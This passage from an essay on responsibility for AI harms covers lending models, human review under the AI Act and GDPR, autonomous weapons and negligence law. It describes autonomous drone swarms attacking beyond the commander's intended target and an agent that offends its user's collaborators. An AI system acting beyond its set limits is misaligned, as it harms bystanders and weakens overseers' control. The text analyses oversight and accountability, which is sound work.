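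With AI, many people meet Kiener's conditions at once. In one of his examples, Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused a crash, but together they do. Kiener holds that each of them must answer for the whole crash. This kind of responsibility is not divided among people, so adding more people does not reduce anyone's responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem therefore does not apply to it, because the theorem requires the shares to add up to exactly 1.

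Kiener calls the result an abundance of responsibility. This creates a problem because there are too many people to question them all, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, suggests that someone who already owes an answer can volunteer to give it, and others may then hold that person answerable without treating them unfairly. He draws partly on the way a state can waive its immunity in international law.

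A volunteer can take on the duty to answer, but not the blame. Agreeing in advance to accept blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does would not put a commander at fault if the commander did nothing wrong. Companies can also decline to volunteer. And an answer may not explain much. Kiener says that "I did my best, but I failed" can be enough when the driver was clearly not at fault. If a dozen people behind a self-driving car each sincerely said something like that, they would acknowledge the victim's loss without explaining why the car sped up.

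### Giving the machine a share

A minority would assign some of the responsibility to the machine. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial agent can be a source of moral harm without intentions or feelings, and that people can respond by correcting, disconnecting or deleting it. More recently, the philosopher Noh proposed sharing duties among humans and AI systems because, as EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility* reports, developers and users typically neither intend nor foresee the harm.

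In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) reaches a similar position by considering what chatbots say. Suppose the lender's chatbot promises a borrower a lower rate. Löhr argues that treating the chatbot as a proxy for someone else does not work, and that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. Either we are wrong to think that chatbots really say anything, or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

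Most philosophers in this debate deny that a machine can be blamed, because blame is addressed to someone who can understand it and be moved by it. Buddeberg, in *Shared responsibility for the use of AI*, accepts that AI systems can influence events in morally relevant ways but denies that they can bear responsibility. Goetze argues that retraining a system with penalties is less like blaming it than like retraining a badly raised dog. This objection concerns existing machines. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* imagines a scientist who replaces a person's cells with microchips one by one without changing what the cells do, and asks whether it is still absurd to think that a machine might feel pain. But feeling pain would not be enough to make a machine responsible, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

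Oimann and Tollon see the old dispute about reactions such as resentment behind the whole debate, and it also bears on whether machines can be responsible. Many philosophers think that a person is responsible because of capacities such as control and knowledge, whatever anyone else thinks. Others follow Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that being responsible depends on our practices of holding one another responsible. On his view, it might matter that people tend to blame machines. But those who share his view usually add that the blame has to be fitting, because otherwise a society could make toddlers responsible by blaming them.

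The more practical objection is that owners could escape liability. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", with a duty to make good any damage they cause. But a robot has only the money that somebody gives it. If its owner gave it little, an injured person could win the case and still go unpaid, because the debt would be the robot's and not the owner's. By 2020 the Parliament had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. Supporters of shared responsibility can reply that the machine's share need not reduce anyone else's. That answers the objection, but it is then hard to see how the machine's share helps the victim.

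### When everyone took care

These positions lead to different conclusions about the night-shift worker. On the handbook chapter's view, the developer and the lender are at least candidates for blame, since they knew that the model would wrongly refuse some people and used it anyway. Königs's reasoning suggests that neither is to blame, because a traditional scorecard drawn up with the same care would also have turned away some good borrowers, and nobody would have been to blame for that. On this reasoning, the model's continued learning is not why they are blameless.

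We cannot find fault by looking at the many people involved, because none of them made a mistake, or by treating the lender as a single agent, because the lender took care. On Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's approach, we would ask whether the model refused too many people like this worker. If it did, the people who released or approved it may be to blame after all, and if it did not, the refusal was bad luck.

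On Goetze's and Kiener's views, the developer and the lender owe the worker an explanation and perhaps an apology. Goetze would add a duty to make amends, for instance by reconsidering the application. The worker would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Holding the model responsible would mean retraining or deleting it, and the worker would still need a person at the lender to reopen the application.

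## Keeping a human in control of the decision

A person who understands a decision and can stop it may prevent harm, whereas explanations, apologies and compensation come after it. This is why many laws on automated decisions require such a person.

Such a person can catch mistakes that a model can't detect from its data. The lender's model had no information about whose late payment it was counting, but a reviewer could have noticed a wrong address or telephoned the applicant. An applicant who says the payment isn't theirs also needs to reach someone who can reopen the file. And if the lender has to employ people who can overrule the model, at least some of its staff will still know how to judge a loan.

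Having staff check a model's decisions can help even when a lender bought the model because it expected the model to judge better than its staff. A reviewer need not be better than the model on average. The review helps as long as the reviewer prevents more harm by correcting bad decisions than they cause by overruling sound ones. The evidence on whether real reviewers manage this is mixed.

### Responding to the right reasons

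"Meaningful human control" became a slogan in the debate over autonomous weapons before anyone had a detailed theory of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide one. They argue that a human's presence is not enough. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on controls very little.

They build on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger, yet be unable to do it, because the phobia does not respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and arrive at two necessary conditions for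 meaningful human control:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

We test for tracking by asking whether the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. One example is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It seemed to work perfectly, but most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and the program was detecting the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

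The lender's model made a similar mistake. The lender deducts points for a late payment because people who have paid late are more likely to do so again. This applicant had not paid late but still lost 45 points, because the model deducts points for any late payment recorded in the file, even if the record describes someone else.

That does not settle whether the system as a whole meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system is perfectly reliable and that people may have to set a threshold. If only one file in ten thousand contains a stranger's late payment, the model might meet the condition and still give this applicant the wrong result. Tracking describes how a system behaves across many cases, so it offers limited comfort to someone whose case went wrong.

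It is also unclear whose reasons count. If the lender cares only about profit and a few lost customers cost it little, the model may follow the lender's reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people who accept their definition can disagree about which reasons are relevant and that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad ends.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) adopts Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between the reasons close to an action and the broader plans and values behind it. The close reason for this refusal was that 570 is less than 600, and the broader one was to avoid lending to people who won't repay. The lender's system followed the close reason exactly but failed to serve the broader one.

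### Someone who understands the system

The idea of tracing comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver, like the driver with epilepsy, is responsible because of a choice made before setting off. With a complex machine, someone other than the person at the controls may have made the earlier choice.

The condition requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the developer's engineers know that the model cannot detect a mismatched record, but assume that the lender's staff will check. The lender's review manager knows that she will have to answer for wrong refusals, but believes that the model verifies identities. Together they have the necessary knowledge, but none of them meets the condition individually. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version of this case and conclude that it contains a responsibility gap.

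That conclusion seems too quick, because the manager could have asked the developer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves hold that users have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do their job properly, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible. The manager is at fault if she never asked, and the developer is at fault for dismissing her question if she did.

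Neither condition requires anyone to approve each refusal. A board member who understood the model and accepted responsibility for the cut-off could satisfy the tracing condition without seeing any files. Handling every file does not satisfy it if the reviewer knows nothing about the model.

### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that a person assigned to oversee a system must meet to reduce its risks. The lender's reviewer could fall short on any one of them.

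| Condition | What it means | How the reviewer could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects | The software accepts an override, but the manager routinely reinstates the refusal |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation, including the risk and how to prevent it | The screen shows the score and the cut-off, but not where the late payment came from |
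| Self-control | The person can choose a course of action and carry it out | By the two-hundredth file of the day, the reviewer can no longer concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other interests | The reviewer earns a bonus for closing cases quickly |

The override that the manager always reverses is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", which only seems to give the person influence. They also point out that some measures meant to improve oversight can weaken it. Having to justify decisions may make a reviewer more careful, but if the lender asks for a written report only for overrides, the easiest course is to agree with the model. Showing the score first can also bias reviewers towards evidence that supports it, so it may help to have them form their own view beforehand.

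Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are also what make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, it is fair to blame a lender's reviewer for missing a mistake if the lender gave them the means to catch it, but not if the lender withheld those means.

The equation works better as a test of whether a review can succeed than as a complete account of who is at fault. A reviewer who skipped the training may know too little to be effective, but most people would still blame them for the mistakes that followed, as they would blame a drunk driver for a crash.

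Reviewers may also feel less involved when their choice is only nominal. In an experiment involving a drone crash, described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. That feeling does not make reviewers less responsible, but it gives them less reason to look closely at the next file.

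### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, divides the duty of oversight between developer and deployer. It classes some uses as high-risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of credit scoring that denies someone a loan.

The European Commission's *Article 14* mainly concerns the developer, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as the circumstances require, these people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret and reverse its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output even when other evidence contradicts it.

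The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the lender, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The lender must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think that it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. Financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

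These articles mostly require that a person can intervene. Article 14 requires people to check the result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. For loan decisions, neither article sets a minimum time for each case or requires the reviewer to open the applicant's file.

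Oversight could therefore appear to meet the requirements even if the reviewer approves decisions without properly checking them. The lender's reviewer might have taken a course on automation bias, had an override button and still confirmed the refusal in 40 seconds. A regulator could reply that someone with 40 seconds per case lacks the necessary support, and that oversight which cannot catch errors is not effective. But the lender may have little evidence of whether its oversight is effective. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have met the duty.

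The loan case also illustrates an omission that Sterz and colleagues found in Article 14, whose list covers understanding the system's output but not its input. The reviewer could have fully understood what a score of 570 meant without learning that it was based on somebody else's late payment. Article 26 requires input data under the lender's control to be relevant and sufficiently representative, which is not the same as being correct about one applicant.

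Even a conscientious lender may be unable to give its reviewers the information they need. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to study hiring systems built on another company's general-purpose model. They conclude that developers may struggle to get technical information from that company, and that the employer using the finished system may then struggle to oversee it.

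### A later start

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet bind the lender. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The European Parliament had approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

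The delay may last much longer for some applicants. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The law firm Cooley explains that this exemption also covers further copies of the same model sold later. A private lender that installs an unchanging model in 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without having to meet either article. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption is less clear for a model that keeps learning, like the one that marked down the night-shift worker, because its behaviour can change a lot while its design stays the same.

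The same regulation relaxed companies' general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Companies must now support staff learning but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that Article 26 still contains the more specific requirement that reviewers be competent and trained.

### When the score is the decision

European data protection law already applies to the loan. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions include decisions that the person consents to or that are necessary for a contract. A lender might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee confirm each refusal.

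The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that a consumer who was refused credit because of a SCHUFA score asked the agency to explain how it had calculated the score and to erase data. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions.

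The court disagreed. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The presence of bank employees did not change this result. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* highlights the court's observation that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

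The ruling requires the scoring agency, not just the lender, to comply with Article 22, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, so, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, it applies even if the affected person never invokes it.

Our lender runs the model itself, so the facts differ slightly. But it refuses everyone who scores below 600, and its reviewer seems to add little. If a bank's staff could not turn SCHUFA's score into a human decision, the lender will find it hard to argue that its reviewer did so in 40 seconds. The ruling applies less directly to the data supplier, which supplied a record rather than a score.

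The court did not define "strongly", and how often staff follow a score is a poor guide to whether they think about it. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 refusals the model recommends are wrong. A careful reviewer finds and overturns exactly those 20, while a careless one overturns 20 at random and, on average, catches fewer than one of the wrong ones. Both agree with the model 98% of the time. A lender could make itself look less dependent on its model by telling staff to overturn more refusals, without asking them to read any more files.

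### Proposals to change the test

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the digital omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The new text would make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

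The proposal has met resistance. A compromise draft circulated among the member states' governments in early 2026 appears to keep Article 22's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The AI provisions moved faster and became the regulation that delayed the AI Act. By June the two parts of the package had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling stand unless the Parliament and the governments agree on an amendment.

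The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and has already changed its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person and includes credit scoring. The Act does not specify how much time or knowledge makes a person's involvement meaningful, but ministers can make regulations on this.

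Failing the British test has milder consequences. The Act allows most solely automated decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must inform affected people and let them make their case, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A British lender therefore has less reason to pretend that a person made the decision. But the applicant's protection then depends on whoever handles the complaint, who could also glance at the 570 and confirm the decision.

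### Control by rules set in advance

All these rules assume there is a moment when a person can look at a decision. But an AI agent may take hundreds of small steps, few of which matter much alone. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that drafts replies and schedules meetings for a researcher, processing dozens of items an hour. If she approves each one, she might as well do the work herself, but if she only reads occasional summaries, she may learn too late that the agent has been offending her collaborators.

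They propose that she control the agent beforehand by specifying its rules, limits and values, and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the rules. A human assistant would learn many of her priorities through training and conversation, but she cannot count on an agent to do so, and has to spell them out. In their view, she must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, much as Kiener's lorry driver must, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

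Singapore's framework for AI agents advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access to data from the start, and to require human approval before certain steps, such as irreversible ones. It also warns about automation bias and recommends checking whether human oversight still works. The framework is voluntary, so an organisation breaks no rule if it lets these approvals become a formality.

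The usefulness of a human checkpoint depends on where it is placed. If an agent handled the whole loan application but needed approval before sending any refusal, the lender would soon have another reviewer confirming refusals in 40 seconds. A narrower rule could send a case to a person whenever a single entry takes an applicant from above the cut-off to below it. That rule would have flagged this applicant's file, and the reviewer would have known which entry to check. It might not have helped the night-shift worker, whose score fell because of a habit spread over many purchases, none of them decisive.

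## Military commanders and AI-assisted targeting

Armed forces also have to choose between approving each action and setting limits in advance, but their mistakes can kill people. Under the existing legal doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be criminally responsible for a war crime that a subordinate committed.

### When a commander answers for someone else's crime

The best-known version of the doctrine is Article 28 of the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, available in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*. It makes military commanders responsible for crimes by their forces if three conditions hold:

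- **Control:** the commander had effective command or authority over the forces, and the crimes resulted from a failure to exercise control properly.
- **Knowledge:** the commander knew that the forces were committing crimes or about to commit them, or should have known in the circumstances.
- **Failure to act:** the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation and prosecution.

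Civilian superiors face a less strict knowledge test than military commanders. According to CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, they are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A general who never asked what a violent unit was doing may therefore be guilty even if a minister would not be for the same failure.

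The doctrine punishes commanders for neglecting their own duties. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, they must make sure their troops know the law of war, prevent breaches and, where necessary, punish those responsible.

### A swarm that loses its target

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which this doctrine is hard to apply. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks and its attacks violate the law of war, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

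Suppose the swarm mistakes a tractor for a tank and kills the farmer driving it. Article 28 makes a commander liable only if a subordinate commits a crime. A soldier who knowingly shot the farmer would have committed one, but the drones cannot form the intent that the crime requires. If there was no crime, the commander is not liable under Article 28 for failing to prevent one.

The other conditions would be hard to meet even if a court treated the swarm as a subordinate. The commander has little control after launch if the enemy jams the radio link. The commander may know that such drones sometimes misidentify vehicles without knowing that this swarm is about to attack a farmer. The commander can ground the drones after the attack, but nobody can punish them.

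Article 28 still applies when people use machines. If an operator deliberately sent the swarm to attack a village, and the commander knew and did nothing, the commander would be responsible just as if the operator had used a rifle.

### What the commander did

The commander also chose to launch the swarm. Someone who orders an attack on civilians is directly responsible for that order, whatever weapon is used.

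Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. With a swarm, most of this work has to happen before launch. The commander could restrict the search to a small area, set a time limit, or have the drones return if the formation breaks up.

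The same protocol also makes the state responsible for everything its armed forces do, and the state may owe compensation for a breach even if no individual is guilty of a crime. But if the commander took every feasible precaution and the swarm still hit the tractor, there may have been no breach, and the farmer's family may have no claim.

### Human Rights Watch and the official reply

In *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that these rules would leave many victims of fully autonomous weapons without justice, because programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability. A commander who deliberately used such a weapon to commit a crime could be convicted, but one who failed to foresee an unlawful attack, or could not stop it, probably would not be. According to a summary by Harvard Law School, whose human rights clinic co-published the report, this lack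 of accountability would mean losing, among other things, the deterrence of future crimes and retribution for victims.

Armed forces reply that the people who field a weapon are responsible for it. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. Sparrow thought it unfair to punish officers for a decision they did not control, but they do control whether to launch. An officer who sends a poorly tested swarm over farmland during the harvest has acted wrongly before any drone picks a target.

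The reply is convincing about who should be answerable, but less so about who could be convicted. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to attack civilians intentionally, and an officer who knew only that the swarm might hit a tractor did not intend to kill a farmer. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required less, accepting recklessness for a similar crime, and American military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty.

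Human Rights Watch therefore has a point about international criminal law, though that law is also lenient towards an officer who is careless with artillery. Autonomy worsens the problem because it removes some of the moments when a person could form criminal intent. A soldier has to look at the farmer and decide to fire, but the officer who launched the swarm may never have known the farmer existed. States could make it a crime to field such a weapon recklessly, and they need not wait for a theory of how a machine commits a war crime.

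### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where, when and against what to launch a weapon, so a person need not approve each target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to some news reports, American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

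The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. Just Security reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. An interceptor with seconds to stop a missile over open sea leaves less time for human judgment than a drone over a town, and may need less of it. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says that Britain uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight" instead, but that the allies' policies rest on the same law.

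The directive is more precise about the weapon, which must complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, or else stop or request more input from the operator. If the commander intended to attack only the original formation, the swarm should have stopped or requested input when the tanks scattered. If the commander meant it to attack any tank in the valley, it could have continued, and the commander would have to justify that broader order.

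The directive also generally requires two senior reviews of an autonomous weapon, which is one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. They must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research and engineering in the second review. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission or intended targets can require both reviews again.

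Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, do not need these reviews. Neither do certain operator-supervised defensive systems, such as those that intercept incoming missiles. The swarm might qualify as semi-autonomous when it is sent to attack a particular formation, but this is less clear once it starts searching for scattered tanks. The armed forces therefore have to decide how it may behave in that situation before they know whose approval it needs.

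Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a weapon acted autonomously or under human control. Just Security gives the example of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone used in Libya's civil war. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its use against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its strikes. The drone's technical abilities don't show whether a human approved the strikes, because an army can require approval even for a drone that could attack without it.

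### Who can check the approvals

The senior reviews create a record of who accepted the risk, but that record stays mostly inside the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed. Breaking Defense reported that the reviews can be waived "in cases of urgent military need" and cited a 2019 statement that no weapon had yet required a review. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited waivers, and noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

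These rules date from January 2023 and are due to change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The memorandum holds commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties, but its accountability clause does not mention targeting. The same month, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). If the provision became law, the Pentagon could not drop that requirement simply by revising its own directive.

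Developers have also tried to limit how armed forces use their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon policy that requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic after it rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Under the June memorandum, agencies must also make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on. There is a democratic case for leaving such decisions to governments. But a developer that cannot restrict how the armed forces use its model is less to blame for that use, and more of the responsibility falls on the officials and officers who decide how to use it.

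### Twenty seconds for each target

AI can also influence an attack without controlling a weapon, by suggesting whom to attack. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published Yuval Abraham's account of an Israeli system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and, at its peak, marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, despite knowing that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though we can't infer from this how many of them the military attacked.

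The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful.

The two accounts conflict about what the system did, but less directly about the checks. The military described what analysts were required to do, while the officers described what they said happened in practice. Both could be true, as with the staff reviews in Robodebt. If the analysts had already studied other intelligence about a target, taking only 20 seconds for final approval might not be a concern. If those 20 seconds were the whole examination, it is hard to see how they could amount to everything feasible.

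In November 2024 a UN special committee criticised Israel for using AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight. The committee relied partly on media reports, so its criticism adds little independent evidence about how long the human checks took.

According to the officers, humans authorised the strikes and senior officers approved a procedure with a known error rate, so there are many people to question. The analysts were human subordinates, so command responsibility could apply if they committed crimes. The difficulty is again intent, because an analyst who sincerely believed a target was a militant did not mean to kill a civilian. A court would have to decide whether accepting a one-in-ten chance of error after such a brief check was careless or something worse.

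A system like Lavender would probably fall outside the American directive, which covers only weapon systems. According to Just Security, it is unclear how the directive applies to AI agents that help plan attacks. The duty to verify targets applies either way, but software that only recommends targets might never go through the senior reviews the directive requires.

### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding.

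Most states wanted a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the UN arms conference. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. The conference works by consensus, so a few states can block what a large majority wants. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

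A non-binding text might attract the states that make these weapons, and governments could revise it more easily as the technology changes. Governments also still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, which makes a precise treaty hard to write. But the law of war already binds them in general terms, and it lacks specific rules on matters such as when a swarm that has lost its target must stop. If the new rules are not binding, a government whose swarm kept searching could still say that it had exercised an appropriate level of human judgment.

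## How existing liability law assigns the loss

A civil court can award compensation for carelessness alone, without the intent that a war crime usually requires. Many lawyers therefore believe that ordinary liability law can already deal with most harm from AI. The most detailed case for this view comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. In July 2026 it published a legal statement on how the private law of England and Wales applies when AI causes unintended harm. The statement does not bind the courts, but Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports that judges have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets.

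The taskforce accepts that AI can be unpredictable, opaque and hard for its users to control. It argues that English judges have coped with disruptive technologies before by gradually extending old rules, and can do so again. This approach has advantages over a special statute. A judge can look at what one hospital knew about one tool, whereas a legislature would have to guess now how people will use AI in ten years. Victims also don't have to wait for a new law.

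An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot owe a duty or pay damages, and a claimant has to find a person or company that can. Companies that deal with each other usually agree by contract who bears which losses. People who have no contract with the company they want to sue mostly have to rely on negligence.

### What a claimant has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and so caused a foreseeable loss. Suppose an AI tool marks a patient's scan as clear and a radiologist agrees, but both have missed a tumour.

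The radiologist owes the patient a duty of care with or without the software. The tool's developer has a less direct relationship with the patient, but according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, it may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to owe a duty if it has sent out updates to deal with risks. A developer still has reason to fix a known fault, because ignoring it makes injuries more likely and looks worse if a court finds that the developer owed a duty anyway.

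The radiologist was not careless if a responsible body of radiologists would have done the same, provided their practice stands up to logical analysis. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), this long-standing test is likely to remain central. A professional who does not understand a tool, or never checks its output, will find the test hard to pass. But a radiologist may also be negligent for not using AI, if a tool is good at finding tumours and competent colleagues rely on it. How much reliance on software is reasonable will change as the tools improve.

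A developer's carelessness is harder to prove when its system learned its own rules. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that a court would probably look at the data the developer supplied and how it tested the results. A claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have struggled to predict how the system would go wrong. Yet the taskforce, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, also considers it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much depends on how precisely a court describes the failure, since the maker of Matthias's lift, for example, could foresee delays but not the particular delay that occurred.

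The patient must also show that the mistake made a difference. If the tumour was already beyond treatment, the claim for a missed chance of a cure fails, however careless the radiologist was. If the hospital should have recorded what the tool displayed but did not, a court may treat the patient's evidence generously and the hospital's critically. Experts can also rerun the tool with different inputs to see whether the result changes.

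In other cases, better records would not help. In *Fairchild* (2002), workers with an asbestos cancer could not prove which employer's asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords held that they only had to prove that an employer's carelessness had materially increased the risk. The taskforce suggests that AI's opacity might justify a similar approach, though A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied the *Fairchild* rule outside personal injury.

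Several careless parties can also cause one harm together. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other using an AI system. Both carelessly discharge the same amount into a river, and together they push the pollution over a threshold. The difficulty is clearer with three plants, when any two discharges would have been enough, because each plant can truthfully say that the pollution would have crossed the threshold without it. This resembles the excuse that Thompson refused to accept from officials. A court can instead ask whether each plant materially contributed to the damage.

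Developers might still argue that the AI's own decision came between their carelessness and the harm. The taskforce compares an autonomous system to a child. Courts do not usually let a careless adult escape liability just because a child then did something deliberate.

### Employers and hospitals

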